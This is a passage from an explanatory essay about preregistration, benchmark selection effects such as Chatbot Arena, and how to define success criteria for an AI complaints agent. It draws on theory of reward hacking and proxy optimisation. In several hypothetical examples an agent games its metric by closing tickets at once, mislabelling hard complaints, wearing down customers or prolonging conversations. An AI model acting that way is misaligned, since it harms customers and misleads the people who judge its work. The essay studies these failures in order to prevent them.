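Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that preregistration addresses the wrong problem, because a statistical test reveals little about a theory when the two are only loosely linked. A vague theory might be compatible with a rise, a fall or no change in the same measure. If a researcher registers "a rise" and then observes one, the theory gains little support, because it would have fit the other results too. A precise theory implies a specific prediction, so readers can tell without a register whether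 the researcher changed it.

Preregistration cannot supply a missing theory, but the arithmetic of the ten outcomes holds without one. Daniël Lakens argues in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (2019) that a registered plan lets readers judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose a false claim. Parapsychology has very little theory, but significant results were still much rarer in its preregistered work. The objection has more force when people want to draw practical conclusions from a test. A developer can decide in advance which chemistry exam score will make it call an AI model dangerous, but that threshold means little unless the developer also knows how exam scores relate to what a person could do with the model's help.

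*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity, which is evidence against another complaint, that advance commitments discourage creative work.

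Prominent advocates of preregistration have also failed to follow it. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had replicated newly discovered effects in 86 percent of attempts, and they credited rigorous methods that included preregistration. They said they had preregistered the article's analyses. They had registered the individual experiments, but not the analysis behind the headline claim. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer examined the project's records and pointed out that its original aim had been to study whether effects shrink as researchers repeat an experiment. The journal retracted the article in September 2024, partly because the authors had chosen outcome measures with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed that their statements about preregistration were wrong but disputed the journal's other concerns. The journal's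 reviewers had missed the problem, but outsiders could find it because, as with the medical trials, the project had left public records.

### Choosing among private test results

AI developers can choose which version of a model to report a score for, just as a drug company can choose which outcome to report. On the website Chatbot Arena, users submit a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also has models on Chatbot Arena.

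Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, and Arena, which runs the site, correctly replied that the difference was within the expected noise. But a company that picks its highest score benefits from that noise. If the 20-point margin represents 95 percent confidence, the standard deviation is about 10, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average.

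Arena estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as users cast new votes on the released model. It also objects that Singh and colleagues used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions in a simulation that showed much larger gains. That simulation does look unreliable, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

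New votes remove luck, but not real differences in how much a version appeals to Arena's users. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model that had both looked strong in internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Arena sees helping companies find their best version as part of its purpose. However, Simon Willison, a software developer, notes that bulleted lists and answers of certain lengths tend to do well with voters, so the version they prefer may not be more useful.

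Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has said that if a company tests more than 10 versions in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until users have cast 2,000 new votes. The new votes deal with luck, but not with the choice of a version that happens to suit the voters. A company could avoid both problems by naming the version it intends to release before testing any.

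### Registering tests of AI systems

Preregistration is still rare in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that the field's publication venues do not require it. NeurIPS, a major AI conference, held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom a researcher has by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the irrelevant number, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for handling outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically fall between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher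 could choose reasonable-looking versions to show that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all or that they do the reverse.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers register the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings and the rules for retrying or discarding answers. If another model will grade the answers, they also register its version and prompt. They must disclose how many prompts and models they tried while designing the experiment. Researchers who want to show that a result holds across models must list all the models beforehand and report on every one. A team that tests three models and reports all three has better evidence than one that tests six and reports only the three that worked.

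John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more because they make it easier to search for a desired result. That is true, but they also make preregistration easier to fake. A researcher can run hundreds of versions in private, pick one that works and register it the same afternoon, which would be very hard with heart patients. The template asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data, but Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie. Vaccaro also overstates the existing evidence a little by citing van den Akker and colleagues among those who found more null results in preregistered studies.

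Companies that test their own models for dangerous abilities have a stake in the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard requires companies to state what evidence could have significantly changed their conclusion about the risk. In an invented example, a company lists five conditions, any three of which would raise the model's risk rating. One is that the model beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks, and another is that novices do at least 30 percentage points better with its help. The company gives the full list to government institutes in Britain and the United States before testing.

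The minimum requirement is weaker than this example, because a company can meet it by writing down the conditions after seeing its results. The company has to say whether it registered them beforehand, in public or with a credible third party, only if it wants full credit. A company that already knows its results can easily set the conditions just beyond them, so most of the protection comes from this optional disclosure.

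The conditions should also be ones that a dangerous model would probably meet. Suppose a company announces that a single harmful answer to any of 520 test prompts would change its mind. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass this test 59 percent of the time, and a model half as dangerous would pass 77 percent of the time, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives formulas for calculating this before running the test.

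Even with good success conditions, someone outside the company has to be able to check the results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered more than 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. Their reporting system does not record commitments made before a test. They leave that to separate preregistration systems.

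### Gaming a registered measure

If a developer names one model and one test in advance, runs the test once and publishes the score, readers can be confident that the developer did not pick the best of 27 versions, but they still don't know how the model came to score well.

Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data, but with different shares of it from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a benchmark with questions similar to Arena's. A version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of its comparisons, and a version with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent, while performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to votes by people. But a developer could register a 45 percent win rate on ArenaHard as its success criterion and reach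 it with the same training. The developer would then have kept every commitment even though the model might be hardly any better at anything else.

Registration therefore does not prevent this kind of gaming, and announcing the measure early can make it easier, as in Texarkana. Hiding the test questions from the system makes gaming harder.

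## How to write down an intended outcome

If the company with the complaints agent registered "tickets closed" as its success criterion, it would learn very little about whether its customers got any help, so it needs a better criterion. Decision analysts, software engineers, medical statisticians and social scientists have each worked out part of how to write one, and their methods follow a fairly natural order. The company first works out what it wants and which quantities would show whether it has achieved it. It then states the result as a fact about the world, specifies whose results count and over what period, and defines the vague words. Finally, it looks for ways to meet the definition without achieving the goal.

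### Ends, means and attributes

In decision analysis, an objective is something that a person wants to achieve by making a decision. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of someone planning a summer holiday, who might want to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep costs down. Some objectives matter in themselves, and others matter only as means. Ralph Keeney usually tells them apart by asking why each one is important. For example, a company wants to close tickets because an open ticket usually means that a customer is waiting, and that matters because the customer has a problem that the company ought to solve.

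The people designing the agent can sensibly stop there. They could go on to "customers stay loyal" and "the company makes money", but those depend much more on prices and competitors than on the agent.

The company also wants to avoid making customers wait for weeks, telling them things that are untrue, and paying claims it doesn't owe. People are bad at listing their own objectives. Across three studies, Bond and colleagues found that participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, so it helps to ask several people, including some customers, to list the objectives and then compare their lists.

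Those people may disagree. Manheim points out that if committee members want incompatible things, there may be no metric that tracks all their goals, and a compromise that ignores the conflict can be incoherent. If the finance department wants fewer refunds and the service department wants happier customers, they should settle that conflict before anyone picks a metric.

The next step is to choose *attributes*, the quantities that show how far each objective has been achieved. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* notes, however, that many decision-makers are given a list of attributes without a chance to consider what they really care about. Most companies probably adopt "tickets closed" this way, because their software already counts closures.

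*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) distinguishes natural, constructed and proxy attributes. A natural attribute is a quantity that people already use and understand, such as days of waiting or euros refunded. A constructed attribute is a scale designed for the purpose, such as a reviewer's rating of how fully the company solved a problem. Proxy attributes, such as "tickets closed", are harder to use than they look. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) recounts an argument by Keeney and Howard Raiffa that valuing options through proxies is complex. To decide what another 100 closed tickets are worth, a manager has to guess, perhaps without noticing, how many of them are solved problems.

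Keeney and Gregory say attributes should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. "Tickets closed" does well on three of these, which helps explain its appeal. Nobody disputes the count, the data cost nothing, and everyone understands it. But it isn't direct, because it doesn't describe what happened to the customer, and it isn't comprehensive, because it leaves out wrong answers and wasted time. A constructed attribute, such as whether a reviewer judges the problem solved, is more direct and comprehensive but costs much more to collect.

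One attribute is rarely enough to describe an intended outcome. *Statement 12* of the Australian Government's standard for AI requires agencies to select several complementary metrics, because relying on one could lead to false confidence. Manheim argues that extra metrics are of little use if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, an agent that closed every ticket immediately would improve the number of closures, the average time to closure and the share of tickets closed after one message.

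### Requirements, specifications and a landing in Warsaw

Software engineers have a strict way of separating what people want from what a machine does. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, the part of the world outside the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything else about the environment. It can therefore refer only to things at the boundary between machine and environment, such as signals the machine receives and actions it can take.

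Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, illustrates the difference between a requirement and a specification with a locked building. The requirement is that only authorised people can enter. A computer can't sense who is authorised, so the specification is to unlock the door when someone enters a valid password. This achieves the requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. They may do so in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they keep forgetting them, the program would still meet its specification without achieving the requirement.

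Jackson and Pamela Zave turned this into a test that Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. It is often written

K, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S is the specification, K is a list of assumptions about the world, and the symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S together. If R doesn't follow, either the specification is wrong or someone has left out an assumption. If R follows but an assumption in K is false, the machine can do everything its designers specified and the requirement can still fail.

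On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed in heavy rain in Warsaw. Its braking systems included ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous if they deploy at the wrong moment in flight, so the requirement was roughly that they should work only when the aircraft is on the runway. The aircraft's computers had to infer that from other signals. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers needed either the same condition or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

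Air traffic controllers had warned the crew about sudden changes in wind, so the pilots came in about 20 knots faster than the usual landing speed. They also banked to counter a crosswind, so the right leg touched down first, 770 metres along the runway. The recorders registered contact on the left leg nine seconds later, 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, with notes by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, explains that the wings hold up more of an aircraft's weight when it is moving fast. Water on the runway probably also kept the wheels from gripping and spinning up. The spoilers and reversers started to work once the left leg compressed, but that was too late for the aircraft to stop on the runway. It ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

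The computers had followed their specification, which wrongly assumed that an aircraft on the runway will always compress both landing-gear legs or spin the wheels on both sides. The reverse assumption, that an aircraft in the air will do neither, caused no trouble, so the link between a measurement and the condition it stands for has to be checked in both directions. The first assumption failed on a wet runway with a strong tailwind, when the pilots particularly needed to brake, and they had no way to override the computers.

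The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, including continuing to land with too much speed and tailwind, so the specification alone was not to blame. They also said the design had limited the crew's use of the brakes, and recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override.

The complaints agent has the same structure. A first version of the requirement might be that the company solves a customer's problem within 14 days. The agent can't observe that directly, because it has access only to messages, order records and the refund system. A typical specification would be to issue a refund when the records show that the company owes one, and to close the ticket if the customer doesn't write back within three days. The requirement follows only with some assumptions:

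- The order records are right about what went wrong.
- Refunds that the system lists as paid reach the customer.
- A customer who still has a problem writes back within three days.

The third assumption is obviously doubtful once it is written down, because some people give up. The agent could also make it less true. If long, repetitive messages wear people down, an agent trained on closures may learn to send them, and a customer's silence will become an even worse sign that the problem has gone away. Easterbrook describes assumptions of this kind as facts that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. That is reasonable for a door lock, but with an optimising system the company should also ask whether the system could raise its score by making any of the assumptions false.

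### Who counts, compared with what

Even "the company solves the customer's problem within 14 days" leaves a lot open. Medical researchers have a checklist for such gaps in the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), published by the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for testing medicines. They use it to define an *estimand*, a precise description of the effect that a trial is supposed to estimate. Researchers state which treatments they are comparing, which patients the question is about, what they will measure for each patient and when, and how they will summarise the results for the whole group. They also state how they will treat *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists, such as a patient starting a second drug or dying.

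Researchers had long described trials by their patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, but as *The estimands framework* explains, that format leaves out information readers need. ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events:

- *Treatment policy:* use the final measurement whether or not the event happened.
- *Composite:* make the event part of the result, for example by counting a patient who stops because of toxic side effects as a failure.
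- *Hypothetical:* estimate what would have happened without the event.
- *While on treatment:* use only what happened before the event.
- *Principal stratum:* ask only about the kind of patient who would, or would not, experience the event.

The choice can greatly change the answer. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 complaints. It solves 600 by itself and hands 200 to human staff, who solve all of them. Customers give up on another 100, and the last 100 remain unsolved for other reasons.

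| Rule | Share of complaints solved |
|---|---|
| Count hand-overs by their final result | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Count hand-overs as failures | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Leave out hand-overs | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| Leave out customers who gave up | 800 of 900 (89%) |

A company that hasn't chosen a rule beforehand can pick whichever figure suits it. The last two rules also give the agent something to exploit, because it could raise its score by handing over every difficult complaint or by wearing out the customers who make them. ICH defines the principal stratum strategy by what would happen to a patient, which is different from dropping cases afterwards. ICH warns that the patients who experience an event on one treatment often differ from those who experience it on another, so comparing the patients who remain can mislead.

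In this case the company wants to know whether customers would be better off if it adopted the agent with human staff as back-up. It should judge each handed-over complaint by its final result and count a complaint as unsolved if the customer gives up. It can randomly assign complaints to the agent or to the existing human team and compare the results. An agent that handed over everything would then do about as well as the humans, so the company should also report how many complaints the agent hands over. Similarly, ICH suggests that drug trials using the treatment policy strategy report how many patients in each group needed additional medication.

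ICH wants researchers to start from the clinical question when they choose the estimand (what the trial estimates), and not let the available data or the method of analysis decide it. Many don't. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials*, read 50 trial protocols and found none that explicitly described the estimand for the primary outcome. Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues (2025), in *Are estimands being correctly used?*, searched 29,212 applications to Britain's Health Research Authority from 2011 to 2020 and found 81 that tried to define at least part of one. Of those 81, 36 percent defined the population correctly. Another 43 percent described the patients who would be in the statistical analysis instead of the patients the question was about, which is much the same mistake as defining complaints by what is in the ticketing system.

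Practice may have improved since 2020, although the experts behind the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* could not agree to require estimands in trial reports. These reviews also measured only whether researchers had filled in the checklist properly, so they give no direct evidence that trials with complete estimands reach better conclusions. The case for estimands rests mainly on examples like the one in the table, where the ambiguity is plain.

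### What does "solved" mean?

The requirement still depends on a vague word. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from the social sciences for measuring concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy. The method has four levels. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, linked to observable things. An *instrument* is a procedure for measuring those things, and applying it produces the *measurements*.

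Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers might decide to consider women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then define demeaning text by particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They choose an instrument only after that, for example by deciding whether linguists, members of those groups or paid crowdworkers will count the patterns. If a colleague then notices that the patterns don't cover common slurs, the fault is in the definition, and training the counters better wouldn't fix it. Keeping the levels apart also lets people without technical skills take part, because a customer can object to a definition of "solved" much more easily than to a scoring program. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, Wallach and colleagues observe that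 AI researchers seem to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument.

"Solved" could mean that the customer is satisfied, that the company followed its policy, or that the customer doesn't complain again. These outcomes don't always occur together. A customer who asks for a refund that the company doesn't owe may be unhappy with a correct answer, while another may be delighted with a friendly message and a voucher without ever learning that the company owed them more. The company might define a problem as solved when the customer has received everything the company owed them under the terms in force when they bought the product, and nobody has told them anything false about it. Writing this definition down lets people who think it should include satisfaction object.

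A team of reviewers could measure this outcome by checking a random sample of complaints against payment and delivery records, and phoning the customer when the records aren't enough. If the reviewers check 1,000 complaints from each group and find about 80 percent solved, the difference between the groups will have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how often AI researchers define what they are measuring. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Most of the articles (78 percent) defined the ability or property they were testing, but 48 percent of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness", so about 41 percent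 of all the benchmarks had a definition that most people would accept. Just over half of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

These figures are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same article agreed only moderately. They may also overstate good practice, since a definition in a published article could have been written after the test questions. Bean and colleagues give an example of the problem with taking questions from whatever is available. The AIME, an American mathematics exam, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it therefore wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

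Loose definitions also make it hard to interpret disagreements between tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Either some of those benchmarks are poor, or they measure different things under the same name, and it is hard to tell which without precise definitions. A precise definition gives researchers something to test a benchmark against, though it doesn't guarantee that the benchmark measures the concept well.

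### Breaking the definition on purpose

The company now has a decent draft criterion: the agent succeeds if the share of registered complaints it solves within 14 days of registration is at least 5 percentage points higher than the human team's. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which people imagine how someone could game a proposed metric and change the metric before anyone has the chance. The company's staff might imagine that a year has passed and the agent has comfortably met the criterion, but customers are no better off, and then try to explain how that happened.

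One explanation is that the agent decides what to register as a complaint. It could label the hardest cases "general enquiries", which would remove them from the count. To close this loophole, the company can define the population as everyone who contacts it about a problem with an order, and start the 14 days at first contact. Reviewers would then sample these people from the log of incoming calls and messages, whatever label the agent had used.

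Managers who want to justify buying the agent could also give it a 5-point win, even if it isn't any good, by moving the best staff out of the human team or leaving its vacancies unfilled. To prevent this, the criteria should record the human team's size and experience beforehand and treat the comparison as void if either falls below that level.

Both repairs change what counts as success and leave the agent free to choose how to achieve it. A rule that the agent must phone every customer before closing a ticket would prevent some abuses, but it would also stop the agent from settling simple cases with one message. Manheim gives a similar warning about schools. If a school measures teachers by classroom hours, they may spend less time preparing lessons. But if the school responds by requiring fixed amounts of every useful activity, teachers can no longer choose what would help their own pupils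 most.

With these changes, the definition looks like this:

| Part | First version | Full definition |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | The agent deals with complaints | Customers promptly get what the company owes them and accurate information, and the company doesn't pay what it doesn't owe |
| Population | Tickets in the system | Everyone who contacts the company about a problem with an order, according to the log of calls and messages |
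| Solved | The agent closes the ticket | Within 14 days of first contact, the customer has everything owed under the terms at purchase, and nobody has told them anything false |
| Comparison | Last quarter | A human team of a stated size and experience, with complaints assigned at random |
| Hand-overs | No rule | Count by final result, and report the number |
| Customers who give up | Count as closed | Count as unsolved, unless records show that they got what the company owed |
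| Instrument | The agent's own records | Reviewers check 1,000 random cases per group, without knowing which group each case belongs to |
| Assumptions | None stated | Payment and delivery records are accurate, and reviewers apply the terms correctly |
| Success | More closures | A share solved at least 5 points higher than the human team's, with no more money paid out in error |

At 15 minutes a case, the reviewers would need 500 hours, far more than it takes to count closures. Manheim suggests spending time on a metric in proportion to its importance and the likelihood of gaming, so the full definition makes sense for deciding whether to adopt the agent but not for planning next week's shifts. The company can keep using closure counts to plan shifts, provided it doesn't train the agent on them.

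There is little evidence for pre-gaming itself. Manheim links it to research by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington and to the *pre-mortem*, a planning exercise popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. In experiments published in 1989, Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave longer explanations, with more reasons drawn from specific events, when they treated an event as certain than when they treated it as possible. This suggests that a pre-mortem can help people produce ideas, but longer explanations aren't necessarily more accurate, and the experiments didn't test whether the exercise makes a metric harder to game. Manheim considers such exercises very helpful when people do them well, but says people often do them poorly. Still, an hour of pre-gaming takes little effort, and it would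 probably have exposed the weakness of the Texarkana contract, since teaching the answers is an obvious way to raise a test score.

People can find only the loopholes they can imagine, and OpenAI's researchers did not foresee the lagoon. The company can find more by training a version of the agent hard against the draft definition in a simulation, then reading the highest-scoring cases. Those cases are a good place to look for errors, as they were with the buggy scoring program. Some loopholes will still remain, and not only because of a lack of effort.

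Easterbrook argues that developers should never treat a statement of the problem as fixed, because they learn more about the problem as they work and the finished system changes it again. This is compatible with pre-specification if the company revises its definition of success freely during drafting, simulations and pilots, then fixes it before collecting the results it will use to judge the agent. Cases from the pilot can't count towards those results, because the company has already used them to decide what success means.

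## Why definitions of complex goals stay incomplete

The company's definition of a solved complaint now has nine parts, but an agent could satisfy all nine while insulting customers or reading out other people's addresses. The company could add rules against both, but somebody would probably soon think of another omission. Economists and AI researchers have studied the harm such omissions cause when a system optimises strongly, and whether more effort could remove them.

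### What optimisation does to omitted features

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who wants to increase several features of the world. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses some of them. A robot changes the world to maximise a proxy that depends on only some of the features. If the robot settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level.

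Suppose the robot had maximised the proxy while an omitted feature was still above its minimum. The robot could lower that feature slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and use them to raise a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy would then go up, so it could not have been at its maximum. This argument holds even if the proxy measures the features it includes without any error.

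Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, x and y, which might stand for happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and the feasible states are those where

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

True value is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximises the proxy will set y to 0, which allows x to reach about 4.25 but reduces true value to about 4.25 as well.

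Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6. The system might first use up the spare resources and then start taking them from y:

| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Optimisation helps at first, but each further gain in x uses up more of y. The last step adds only 0.08 to x and uses up a whole unit of y. If the world starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, full optimisation ends in the same place, but the true value there is slightly above 4.

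A proxy that covers more features usually does less damage, so a longer list of objectives is worth having even if it is never complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, so the best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. If none of them can fall below zero, maximising one alone gives a total of 10, maximising the sum of two gives 14.1, and maximising the sum of three gives 17.3.

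### When the loss outweighs the gain

Driving an omitted feature to its minimum isn't always bad, since the feature may matter very little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, which Neth calls Compactness. Roughly, it requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the available resources or is worse than any chosen standard. They prove that under this condition, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided some omitted feature can fall far enough.

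Neth objects that the condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the two-feature example satisfies it, but a world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because y can't go below 0. Ruling out this case requires the proviso about how far features can fall. The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. For example, suppose true value is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, instead of x + y. Both measures rank every state the same way, so optimising x does the same harm, but Compactness no longer holds.

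Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance:* in every feasible state that maximises true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance:* at least one omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

If Minimal Balance holds, fully optimising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. If Actual Balance holds, the result is worse than doing nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same standard in their definition of reward hacking. Actual Balance gives the right answer for both starting points. With y at 0, true value can't exceed 4.25, which is worse than a starting value of 6 but better than one of 4.

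Given the theorem about omitted features, assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion. It is still useful, because people writing a definition can use it to check whether they have left out anything whose complete loss would outweigh every possible gain in what they measure. If a company scores its agent on closed tickets, truthfulness is an obvious candidate. The answer also depends on the starting point, because a company whose customers already get slow, wrong answers has less to lose from crude optimisation than one that treats its customers well.

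Neth also measures the loss from optimising the proxy. In the two-feature example, maximising x instead of true value loses about 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.4 units, so finding out the true objective and optimising that would be worth up to 2.4 units. Another solution is to hold the omitted features fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that gains on a suitable proxy are then gains in true value, and in the example, holding y at 3 lets true value reach 6.58, very close to the best possible. But a feature is hard to hold fixed if nobody has thought of it or can measure it.

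Definitions can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state, as if that state were valuable in itself. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward but sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a long time. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward therefore stays at the intermediate state. Similarly, if a company gives an agent a small bonus for keeping customers in conversation, because conversations often lead to solutions, the agent could prolong them.

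### Proxies that never mislead

A company might accept an incomplete proxy if raising its score could never make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy *unhackable*. More precisely, a proxy is unhackable over a set of policies (complete rules for how a system behaves) if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

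"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any policy with a higher score cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for neglecting the kitchen.

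That second proxy is safe only because the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If the robot can also choose at random, it could clean only the attic, and do so half the time, earning an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time therefore raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, because the house is dirtier on average.

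Skalse and colleagues prove that when a set of policies leaves room for small adjustments in every direction (formally, when it contains an open set), an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The only exception is when the true reward is the same for every policy. This is because a reward is a direction in the space of possible behaviours, as in the work of Karwowski and colleagues. If two rewards point in different directions, a system with room to move can take a small step that increases one and decreases the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because there is still room to move among them.

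The theorem's assumption excludes finite lists of policies, such as the set of all policies that never act at random in the finite environments the paper covers. For such lists, Skalse and colleagues find in a second theorem that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that theorem by adding the condition that the policies differ in more than one direction. If there are only two policies and one is truly better, any proxy that distinguishes between them must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

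A system in training can usually adjust its behaviour by small amounts, so an incomplete reward will be hackable. A company choosing among five finished agents has a finite list, and a pass mark is unhackable if no agent that fails is better than one that passes, even if the test ignores a great deal. However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. To confirm that it has found one, the company would need to know how good the five agents really are.

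A hackable proxy may also be harmless in practice. Under this definition, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy washes no dishes but solves climate change, although a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues accept that it may be, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a system in a controlled setting, then checking its behaviour before deployment.

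### Weaker rewards for what people can measure

Economists had already studied a similar problem in pay schemes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when employers have good measures of output. In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous and pays attention to detail. The builder is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between speed and quality. If the job is worthless without any attention to quality, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality.

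Suppose the value of the job is the hours spent on quality multiplied by the hours spent on speed. A builder on a fixed wage who works eight hours and splits them equally, as the homeowner asks, produces a value of 16. A bonus for speed might persuade the builder to work ten hours, but all ten would go on speed, so the value would be zero.

In less extreme cases, the employer should weaken the reward without removing it. If the measurement is exact, the best reward for each extra unit of measured work is

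B₁ − B₂d,

where B₁ is the value of that unit, B₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and d is 0.5, the employer should pay 6. If B₂ is 24, the formula gives −2, so the employer should discourage the measured work even though it is valuable. But if doing more of one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the reward should be higher than 10.

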